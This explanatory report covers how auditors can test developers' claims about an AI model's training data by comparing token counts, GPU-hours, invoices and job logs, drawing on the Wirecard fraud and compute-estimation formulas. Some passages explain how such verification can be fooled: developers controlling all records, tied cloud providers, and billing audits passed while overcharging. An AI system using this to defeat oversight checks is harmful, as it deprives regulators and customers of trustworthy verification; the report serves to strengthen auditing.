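# Cross-checking training-data records against compute, billing and storage logs

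## What a training run uses and which records it leaves

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by processing a large body of text, its training corpus. The contents of the corpus affect what the model can do, so developers sometimes remove hazardous material before training and then tell customers or regulators that they have done so. In such a lineage claim, the developer says that it trained a given model on a given corpus, that a given filtering process produced the corpus, and that nothing else went into the training. Cross-checking means comparing the claim with traces of the training run, such as the computing it used, the cloud provider's bills, the cluster's job records and the log of files read from storage.

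Developers have reason to filter training data. A model trained on virology papers, for example, might give better help with harmful biology (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and from the practice tasks it used in later training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own hacking test the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The gap is evidence that the measures had some effect, but an outsider can't use it to work out which documents the model was trained on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)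 points out that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, often omit even the amount of data filtered.

An auditor may inspect the filtered corpus and find that the samples look clean and the filtering code works as described. The auditor must still determine whether the released model was trained on that corpus. The files alone aren't enough to establish this, because a developer can store a clean corpus without training on it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a developer could misreport its training data. They proposed tests on the data, code and intermediate copies of the model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a later system in which developers stream a run to a public verifier. Compute, billing and storage records are much cruder evidence, but many already exist because someone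 needed them to run the machines or get paid.

### From stored text to a saved model

A run on a public machine is the easiest to follow. Apertus is an open Swiss language model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The Apertus team trained it on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training largely from the centre's perspective.

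Most of the text came from existing archives. Some researchers also crawled the web from the centre's machines, for instance to check which sites had opted out. Internet providers that had no part in the project raised alerts because the traffic looked like an attack, so the data collection left a trace with them too.

A tokeniser then cut the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaced every token with a number. The output was about 63 terabytes in roughly 2,800 binary files, each with a small index marking where documents begin and end. The best set-up needed about 60 node-hours (a node is one server in the cluster), and the speeds the team measured while tuning ranged from 51 to 72 million tokens per second per node. At the top speed, 60 node-hours would yield about 15.6 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 15 trillion as the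 length of the 70B training run. The two figures are close, though "about 60" is a round number and the comparison checks only the amount of text.

A token count also means little without the name of the tokeniser. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, notes that its smallest model, which has a smaller vocabulary, turns the same text into more tokens than the others do.

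During training, a program called the data loader reads the token files and sends them to the chips in batches. One pass over the whole corpus is an epoch. Developers may repeat some or all of the text, so the number of tokens seen in training can exceed the number of unique tokens in the corpus. For example, three epochs over 5 trillion unique tokens and one epoch over 15 trillion both give 15 trillion tokens seen. If the files sit in rented storage, the provider can log each read. A sample entry in *Log format in CloudWatch Logs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the requester, the file name, the time and the number of bytes sent. The provider writes these entries, but according to AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, it delivers them to a destination the customer chooses.

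In each training step, the model runs on the chips and predicts each next token in a batch. The software then measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters. Multiplying the tokens per batch by the number of steps gives the total tokens processed. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, processed 33,554,432 tokens per step for 210,000 steps in its first phase, or 7.05 trillion tokens.

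Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of tokens processed and the number of parameters active on each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has about 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion at a time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

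Providers and computing centres count GPU-hours and don't bill by FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use, or reserved, for one hour, so the count can include time when the chip is idle. *Apertus* reports around 6 million GPU-hours for the main 70B run and calls this an underestimate, because it leaves out the loading of weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime.

Converting GPU-hours to FLOPs requires the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so the same chip can do three times as much training computation in an hour at 60% as at 20%.

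A scheduler decides which job gets which machines. Apertus and K2-Horizon both ran under Slurm, a widely used scheduler. A basic Slurm job record can hold the job name, user name, allocated nodes, and start and completion times, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of Slurm's documentation. A long run normally leaves many such records. The Apertus team chained its jobs so that each one saved its progress shortly before reaching its time limit and the next resumed from there.

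A training job periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that point in the run, often with the rest of the training state. Apertus wrote one every 250 steps. K2-Horizon wrote them about as often, but its team deleted older checkpoints to free space and usually kept only one every 5,000 steps, so anyone inspecting the run later will find roughly a twentieth of them.

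The holders of these records differ from one project to the next. The usual pattern is this:

| Step | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering | Source lists, filter settings, counts of documents kept and removed | Developer |
| Tokenising | Token files and their indexes | Developer |
| Reading from storage | Access log, where someone has switched it on | Written by the storage provider, kept by the customer |
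| Loading batches | Data order, random seeds, position in the corpus | Developer |
| Running on chips | Job records | Whoever operates the cluster: the developer, a cloud provider or a computing centre |
| Paying for chips | Invoices and usage records | Cloud provider, with a copy at the developer |
| Monitoring progress | Training log of steps, error and speed | Developer, sometimes on an outside tracking service |
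| Saving the model | Checkpoints | Developer, sometimes with copies in rented storage |

A developer that owns its cluster may hold nearly all the records in the table. The Apertus arrangement was better for an auditor because the centre ran the machines and the scheduler, while the scientific teams wrote the training recipe and the launch scripts. K2-Horizon falls between these two cases, since its team copied checkpoints to Amazon's storage and published the logs of 58 training runs on a site owned by the cloud company CoreWeave.

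Records also go missing for innocent reasons. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, documents its experiments unusually carefully, but the log of one run is incomplete. The tracking service no longer returns the log, and the local copy has disappeared. Only 74 readings survive from after step 19,000, and all those expected between steps 24,710 and 33,000 are missing. Repeating the run would not reproduce the missing readings exactly, because training is not fully deterministic. For that reason, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats the record made at the time as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

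Some teams have started to document training runs as they happen. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models in which each of five stages, from training to evaluation, produces a manifest, with one copy stored beside the output and another in a central registry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also recording human decisions, including approvals to start a large run and exceptions for particular data sources. Both kinds of record would save an auditor a lot of searching, but the developer would still write most of the entries.

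### The four parts of a lineage claim

"We trained this model on this filtered corpus and on nothing else" sounds like one statement, but it contains four, and they need different evidence:

- Identity: the text used in training was this corpus.
- Quantity: the model saw this many tokens.
- Attribution: this run produced this model.
- Exclusivity: the developer used nothing else.

Totals are most directly useful for checking how much data was used. Training the same model on more tokens takes more arithmetic, more reading from storage and, at a given utilisation, more GPU-hours. If a developer reports 15 trillion tokens but the chips could have processed only 5 trillion, something in the account is wrong.

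Total compute tells an auditor almost nothing about which data a model was trained on, because chips perform the same operations on a thousand tokens of virology as on a thousand tokens of cookery. The K2-Horizon team, for example, replaced the data mixture of its largest model after the first 210,000 steps, raising the share of web text. The architecture and batch size stayed the same, so each step needed the same arithmetic before and after. The training log shows that the average error rose from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the old phase to 1.10 over the first 100 of the new one, but the team also discarded part of the training state at the switch, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new mixture. Total compute can help identify the data only indirectly, when two candidate corpora differ in size and the auditor knows how often the developer repeated each.

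Attribution requires records that identify a particular model, and totals do this poorly. Four of the K2-Horizon models each trained on 21.92 trillion tokens from the same corpus, so the token count cannot distinguish them. The 7B and 32B models even saw identical batches at every step. A compute total would separate the small models from the large ones, but not two models of the same design trained on the same number of tokens.

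Runs also fork and merge. When training went wrong, the K2-Horizon team returned to an earlier checkpoint and abandoned the steps since then. The deepest rollback, on the 7B model, rewound 22,124 steps, so about 440 billion tokens' worth of computing contributed nothing to the released weights. For most of the models, the next stage of training started from an average of several checkpoints, and the largest model merges five separately trained specialists. An auditor tracing a job record to a released file has to follow these rollbacks and merges. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, would help to tie a record to one set of weights, but Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely bind their training claims to the model files this way.

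Exclusivity is the hardest of the four to support because it is a negative claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that the declared uses of computing are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A measured total for the whole cluster can help with the second task. If it exceeds everything the developer has declared, the difference, called the residual, needs an explanation.

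Unexplained compute use may well have an ordinary explanation. The successor to Apertus had a reservation on Alps that grew from about 150 to 600 nodes, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says that related projects shared it, including preparation for later training stages. The production runs used 256 nodes for the smaller model and 512 for the larger. A bill for that reservation would cover more than the two models, and someone would have to divide it among the projects. A small amount of unexplained use on one cluster also gives no information about training on a different cluster.

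The strength of an exclusivity claim also depends on which stages of training it covers. After 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected text, then on practice tasks, then on demonstrations. A statement about only the pretraining corpus would omit these later stages, and hazardous material could enter at any of them. Moonshot's claim did at least cover its practice tasks.

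### A hypothetical run

In this example, a developer reports training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips at 40% utilisation. The parameter and token counts match those of the larger Apertus model, and 40% is the middle of the range Erben and colleagues give.

Some of these four numbers are easier to check than others. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, and a cloud provider or computing centre should know how many chips it supplied. The token count and the utilisation normally come from the developer's own logs.

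## When two records count as independent evidence

Agreement between two records supports a claim only to the extent that the records would have disagreed if the claim were false. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run shows an auditor a training log and a technical report, and both give 15 trillion tokens. If someone copied the report's figure from the log, the match adds no evidence that the figure is correct. A cloud provider's invoice for roughly the number of GPU-hours needed to train on 15 trillion tokens would be stronger evidence.

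A likelihood ratio measures how much support the agreement gives:

likelihood ratio = P(records agree, if the claim is true) ÷ P(records agree, if the claim is false)

An auditor can multiply the earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. As an invented example, suppose an honest developer's records agree with the invoice 95% of the time (lost logs and clerical errors account for the rest) and a false claim would agree with it 10% of the time. The ratio is then 9.5, and an auditor who started at even odds should now be about 90% confident. For the copied figure, agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

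Another record with a ratio of 9.5 would raise confidence to about 99%, but only if it is independent of the invoice. Independent here means that the record is no more likely to miss a false claim when the invoice has missed it. A second copy of the invoice would leave the auditor's confidence at 90%.

### The argument in four premises

An auditor who treats matching records as support for a lineage claim relies on four premises:

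1. Separate processes made the records.
2. Separate parties control them.
3. If the claim is true, the records will agree.
4. If the claim is false, they will disagree.

An auditor can easily break the first premise by accident. Training software usually calculates utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second. If the auditor then uses that utilisation and the GPU-hours to calculate the token count, the result is bound to match the recorded count, because the utilisation was derived from it. In the hypothetical run, a utilisation of 40% supports the figure of 15 trillion tokens only if the 40% came from a separate source, such as measurements on similar models.

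Two records made by separate processes still aren't independent evidence if one party can edit both. A scheduler and a training program are separate software, so comparing their output is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but a developer that runs its own cluster administers both. DeepSeek, for instance, published both the token count and the GPU-hours for its V3 model, so a match between them shows only that DeepSeek's account is consistent.

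The third premise is roughly right, but it has many innocent exceptions. A complete bill for the Apertus run, for example, would show more GPU-hours than the published figure, which leaves out downtime. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, as it is in company audits. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), requires an auditor who finds two sources inconsistent to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter.

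The fourth premise causes the most trouble, because a lineage claim can be false in many ways. An invoice from an honest provider should reveal that a developer tripled its token count, at least if the auditor has a good estimate of the utilisation. It would not reveal that the developer skipped the filtering and trained on the same number of tokens. So even when the provider is honest, the same invoice can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for how much data was used and about 1 for which data it was.

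### Ranking records by who controls them

The records from a training run fall into a rough order, from the most to the least under the developer's control:

| Control | Examples | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the developer | Model card, filtering report | The developer |
| Measured on the developer's machines | Training log, job records on its own cluster | The developer, as administrator of the machines |
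| Held by a supplier | Invoices, usage records | The supplier, and anyone who passes the record on |
| Metered by an outsider | Electricity or network readings | The meter's operator |

More independent records tend to be less precise. A training log can give the exact number of tokens in every step, while an electricity meter gives only total energy use, from which someone has to infer the amount of computing. An auditor will usually want both, with the outside record as a rough check on the detailed one.

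The ranking follows the rules of financial auditing fairly closely. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A cloud invoice is therefore generally more reliable when it comes from the provider than when the developer supplies it as a file. When a company hands over electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must find out how the company received and stored it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help if they are unreliable, because under the standard quantity cannot make up for poor quality.

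The stronger procedure is confirmation, in which the auditor writes to the outside party. PCAOB's *AS 2310* has the auditor choose what to confirm, then send the request and receive the reply directly. It also says that a blank form, which asks the other party to fill in the amount, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already states it. "How many GPU-hours did this customer use between March and June?" is a better question for a cloud provider than "Can you confirm 6 million?" The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), the British version of the international standard, explains that someone may reply to a request without checking that the stated figure is right. But blank forms take more effort, so fewer people answer them.

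These standards cover only company accounts, but an auditor of a training run could borrow the procedures. The FRC warns that reading a third party's data through a software interface may show that the recorded amounts are accurate without showing that the record is complete. This is especially relevant to exclusivity, because an auditor who asks the provider only about the jobs on the developer's list won't learn of a job the developer left off. The auditor should instead ask for a list of everything the developer ran in the period, under all its accounts. Under the PCAOB's confirmation standard, company auditors should similarly consider asking a bank about a client's other dealings, such as credit lines, as well as its cash balance.

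### Confirmations that came from the audited company

Wirecard's auditor had confirmations from outside the company, but they were false. In June 2020 the German payments company announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. A third party holds escrow money on behalf of others, so in principle an auditor could check the balance with someone other than Wirecard.

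*Prosecution calls for up to 10 years’ jail for S’porean* (Alkhatib, 2025) reports from Singapore court documents that in February 2016 the auditor, EY, asked Citadelle, a Singapore firm, to confirm the balances it was supposed to hold for Wirecard. The next month Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, sent draft wording to a Citadelle director, R. Shanmugaratnam, who put it on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY. Citadelle did not hold the money. Between 2016 and 2018 Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters, covering nearly €1.1 billion.

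Wirecard supplied the content of the letters EY received, so they would have matched Wirecard's accounts whether or not the money existed. EY had appeared to meet the standards by writing to an outside firm and getting a direct reply, but the letters' likelihood ratio was close to 1, and 13 of them were no better than one. The same weakness affected other figures in the accounts. A report for the German parliament's inquiry found that EY seemed to have checked the existence and amount of some revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the trustee and Wirecard's business partners, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

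The court found that the trustee, Shanmugaratnam, issued the letters to keep a business relationship going, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). He received ten years in prison and has said he will appeal. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors are now to consider what they know about a confirming party's motives and possible bias when choosing whom to ask.

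A confirming party can also mislead an auditor without meaning to. Shanmugaratnam's brother, the sole director of another firm, was jailed for four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard, as the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) reports. An account manager at a cloud provider who signs whatever total the customer supplies would create the same problem.

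EY did once have two records that disagreed. Citadelle's first response in 2016 did not support the €150 million that Wirecard reported, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the response covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent Wirecard the second confirmation that same day. The disagreement was the most useful evidence EY had, but the explanation for it came from the company under audit. An auditor who finds a gap between a cloud bill and the declared training runs should ask the provider about it before accepting the developer's explanation.

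EY could also have asked a better source: OCBC, the Singapore bank where the money was supposedly held. A single enquiry to the right department there might have been stronger evidence than all 13 letters. But from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check with the bank directly and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported.

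EY disputes that it broke the rules. In Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*, an EY auditor argues that relying on trustees' information met the standards of the time. But Germany's audit watchdog found a breach of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It imposed a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on new audits of public-interest companies, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

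A bank's letter is only as reliable as the person who issues it. Accounting Today reports that EY later received statements from the trustees' banks declaring that the accounts were real, but the banks' top managers then admitted in interviews that the statements were spurious. In the Munich trial over Wirecard's collapse, Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run a Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, testified that in later years he created both bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf, according to The Irish Times. If his testimony is true, documents that seemed to come from a bank and a trustee had the same author. The verdict on former chief executive Markus Braun and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

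### More disclosure from the same party

A study of the related problem of AI billing suggests that transparency, which developers sometimes offer as an answer to distrust, isn't enough. Many AI companies charge customers by the token, and some charge for reasoning text that the customer never sees. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three published methods for auditing such bills and found that a dishonest company could pass all of them while overcharging.

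The CoIn method checks whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer. It missed overstatements that averaged 1,469%, enough to turn a correct charge of $100 into about $1,569. PALACE estimates from the answer how long the reasoning should have been. With PALACE, overstatements reached 247% when the auditor's estimates relied on data from the audited company. A statistical test for cases where the customer can read all the reasoning still missed an overstatement of about 51%.

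Hoque and colleagues trace these failures to two conditions. The audits check something related to the token count, such as plausibility, rather than the count itself, which leaves what the researchers call a proxy gap. The company also controls the evidence and can often see in advance whether it will pass. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, since the smallest overstatement came where the customer could see the most, but it didn't close the gap, and the methods differ too much for a clean comparison. The study covers only three methods, and the researchers say it doesn't rule out a robust audit.

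A training audit can run into both conditions. The developer could hand over filter settings, data manifests, training logs and job records that all agree. Each extra file has some value because it gives the auditor another chance to find a careless inconsistency. But if the developer controls every file, the auditor still has no evidence from anyone else.

A company's control over its records can matter less if it must commit to them before the check is chosen or the other records are seen. When Hoque and colleagues had the auditor choose a new scoring model after the company had committed to its records, the share of fabricated reasoning that passed CoIn's scoring fell from 73% to at most 28%. In a training audit, the developer would similarly put its token count, dates and number of chips in writing before anyone sees the provider's figures. A later match would then be stronger evidence,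 because the developer could not have fitted its account to the bill.

The stronger remedies in the study all use evidence the company does not control, such as secure hardware that signs a token count, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that repeats the work. Even a signed count can show only how many tokens passed through the counter, not that the model generated them.

### Developers tied to their cloud provider

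When a developer rents chips from an unrelated company, the bill is decent evidence of GPU-hours. The provider loses money if the bill is too low and the developer loses money if it is too high, so each has a reason to correct the other's mistakes. The bill is weaker evidence if the provider owns a stake in the developer or depends heavily on its business, because the provider may then also gain if people believe the developer's claims.

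To account for this in the earlier arithmetic, let *c* be the chance that the provider would support a false figure. The invoice then matches a false claim with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.10. If *c* is 20%, that probability is 28%, the likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to about 3.4, and the auditor's confidence after a match drops from 90% to 77%. Better measurement can't make up the loss, because even if an honest provider's invoice never matched a false claim, the ratio could not exceed 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which gives a confidence of 83%. To do better, the auditor has to reduce *c* or find another source.

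The largest developers often have close ties to their compute providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and Meta, which mainly supplies its own computing. The paper proposes that compute providers keep records of their customers' use, verify some of it and report to governments where the law requires. To address close ties, it would apply the same obligations to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by classing its computing as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer.

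That rule would close an obvious loophole and ensure that someone keeps the records, but it would not make the records independent. If one company owns both the data centre and the AI laboratory, the usage report still comes from the developer's own company, so it belongs with measurements on the developer's own machines in the ranking above. Legal penalties for false reports or a separate compliance department could lower *c*, but an auditor would need some evidence that they work.

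Financial auditing has a stricter rule for a similar situation, in which an intermediary carries the auditor's confirmation requests and the replies. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor should not use an intermediary whose controls the company can override, for example through ownership or a business relationship. A cloud provider answers the questions rather than carrying them, so the rule doesn't apply directly, but the reason for it does. If a provider is closely tied to the developer, the auditor should treat its figures as the developer's own and look for a source further removed from the developer, as EY could have gone past the trustee to the bank. For a data centre, that source might be the electricity supplier.

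The auditor could also visit. The PCAOB's evidence standard counts observation as evidence but notes that it covers only the moment of the visit and that people may behave differently when watched. Unannounced visits would help with the second problem, but Heim and colleagues note that the regulatory schemes they examined had not developed robust random inspections.

Removing the ties would mainly improve the evidence about quantity. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could estimate how much computing a customer used and recognise whether it was training a large model. They found that a provider could not verify what type of data the customer trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data.

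## Checking token counts against training compute

Training on 15 trillion tokens takes a certain amount of arithmetic, and a developer's GPU-hours limit how much arithmetic its chips can have done. An auditor can test the quantity part of a lineage claim by estimating the training compute from the token count and from the GPU-hours, then checking whether the two estimates agree.

### Two estimates of the same compute

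The parameter-based estimate starts from the model and its data. To predict the next token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so each active parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The training software then has to trace the error back through the layers and calculate an adjustment for every parameter. As Erben and colleagues explain, this backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the prediction, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

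C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens seen, including repeats. For the hypothetical run, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

NVIDIA puts the H100's theoretical peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second, so the hypothetical run needs about 4.4 million GPU-hours. On 8,192 chips, the run would take 22.5 days.

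Utilisation is the hardest of these quantities for an outsider to check, so the useful step is to set the two estimates equal and solve for it:

implied utilisation = (6 × N × D) ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The auditor takes the token count from the developer, the GPU-hours from the provider and the peak speed from the manufacturer, then asks whether real training runs reach the utilisation that comes out. For the hypothetical run, different invoices would lead to different conclusions:

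| GPU-hours on the invoice | Implied utilisation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 118% | The chips cannot have processed 15 trillion tokens |
| 3.0 million | 59% | Possible, but unusually efficient |
| 4.4 million | 40% | Consistent with the claim |
| 8.8 million | 20% | Possible, but inefficient |
| 13.3 million | 13% | Much of the computing needs another explanation |

The check works much better against a developer that overstates its token count than against one that understates it. No chip can exceed 100% of its peak throughput, so an invoice for fewer than about 1.8 million GPU-hours would disprove the claimed token count, at least for H100s running in BF16. An invoice can't disprove an understated count in the same way, because chips can always sit idle or run inefficiently. This limits the check's use for lineage claims, where the main worry is undeclared extra data. At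 the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, an invoice for 4.4 million GPU-hours is consistent with anything from 7.5 to 22.5 trillion tokens.

### What the simple formulas leave out

The factor of 6 leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step which compares each token with others in the same sequence. Longer sequences require more comparisons, so compute per token rises with length. In NVIDIA's formula for Llama 3.1 405B, the length-dependent term is 12 × layers × model width × sequence length. With 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, this is about 0.2 trillion FLOP per token. The simple formula gives 2.43 trillion, so attention adds about 8%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it would add 3.2 trillion, more than the rest of the model uses.

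Teams count the compute used to compare tokens with one another in two ways. Each token in a language model draws only on earlier ones, so software can skip about half the comparisons, but some teams count them all anyway. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's utilisation as 43.73% counting all the comparisons and 38.94% counting only the necessary half, with the chips running at the same speed. An auditor who compares an implied utilisation with a published one therefore has to find out which convention the publisher used.

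For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so an auditor who put the total into the formula would overestimate the compute 18-fold. The auditor can't work out the active count from the size of the weights file alone, and also needs the configuration, which sets how many experts handle each token. The released model may also leave out parts that the developer trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model with an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, which users can discard afterwards.

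With the right N, the simple formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3. Zhao and colleagues put the actual figure at about 250 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The model's published dimensions imply that the necessary half of the attention comparisons should take about 31 billion FLOP per token.

Chips also repeat some arithmetic to save memory. Training software can discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If it recalculates everything, each token requires an extra forward pass, which brings the total to 8 FLOP per parameter. The training-time formula for Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, has an 8 where the simple formula has a 6, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). MFU doesn't count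 the repeated work, so a chip running at 53% of its peak with full recomputation has an MFU of 40%. DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps that take little compute, and Meta avoided recomputation for Llama 3 at the usual sequence length of 8,192.

An H100's peak speed depends on the number format, doubling from BF16 to 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format. When NVIDIA tested Llama 3.1 405B on 576 chips, a training step took 17.5 seconds in BF16 and 11.0 seconds in FP8, which correspond to 55% and 44% of the respective peaks. Training was therefore about 1.6 times as fast in FP8, compared with a theoretical gain of two times. An auditor who divided the FP8 run's speed by the BF16 peak would get 87% and might wrongly accuse the developer of overstating its token count.

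Finally, a bill includes time when the chips do nothing useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the 405B model, 419 of them unexpected. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If 90% of the billed time is useful, a run with an MFU of 40% during that time has an implied utilisation of 36%. Rollbacks also lower implied utilisation, because the developer pays for steps that it later abandons. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving abandoned branches out of a model's declared compute. This makes sense for a regulatory threshold, but it means the bill covers more compute than the developer declares.

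Long texts, recomputation, downtime and undeclared training all lower the implied utilisation when an auditor uses the simple formulas. A low figure is therefore weak evidence of undeclared training until the auditor has corrected for the other causes, and most of those corrections need details that only the developer has.

### How closely the estimates agree

Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cite earlier work that found the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some of the inputs. They also compare 23 pairs of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which differed by a factor of 1.4, give or take 0.68.

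Guessing utilisation would produce an error of about a factor of two. An analyst who assumes 40% when the true figure is 20% will double the compute estimate, and one who assumes 40% when it is 60% will underestimate compute by a third. The parameter-based estimate is much more precise when the analyst knows the model's design. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed one, a gap of about 6%.

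That gap can be reproduced. Erben and colleagues assume that about 5% of the training used sequences of 131,000 tokens and the rest used sequences of about 8,000. Applying NVIDIA's attention term to that mixture, and counting only the necessary comparisons, gives 4.07 × 10²⁵. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Meta's paper describes raising the length in six stages, so not all of the 5% ran at full length. An error of a few percent in the arithmetic matters much less than the error in the utilisation, which can be tens of percent.

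A factor of two is far outside the 30% error that EU guidelines allow in reported training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken its reporting duties. A tenfold allowance may be reasonable for deciding whether a model belongs in a regulatory category, but it's much too loose for a lineage claim, because a developer could claim 15 trillion tokens when its chips had processed 150 trillion.

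They also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the official figure. In an audit this would be a mistake, because averaging hides the disagreement the auditor is looking for. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot by itself expose fraudulent reporting.

### DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and some people suspected that the company had misreported its training costs. Epoch AI found misreporting implausible, partly because of the implied utilisation.

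DeepSeek's figures for V3's pretraining are 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours. The simple formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the number of seconds in 2.664 million hours gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, note that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but a slower network connection. The implied utilisation still depends heavily on which peak speed the auditor uses:

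| Assumed peak | Operations per second | Simple formula | With 250 billion FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, same as the H100 | 1,979 trillion | 17% | 19% |
| FP8, Epoch AI's figure | 1,500 trillion | 23% | 26% |
| BF16, same as the H100 | 989 trillion | 35% | 39% |

Epoch AI arrived at 23% by assuming that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with a lower peak speed. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes servers with eight chips joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast internal connections. This suggests DeepSeek had the faster version, so 17% is a better FP8 figure.

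No single peak throughput fits the whole run, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy matrix multiplication in FP8 but kept attention and several other parts of the model in more precise formats. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, used the BF16 peak to calculate their 38.94% utilization figure. The same run can look wasteful or well managed depending on this choice, so a developer and an auditor should agree on the peak before either calculates utilization.

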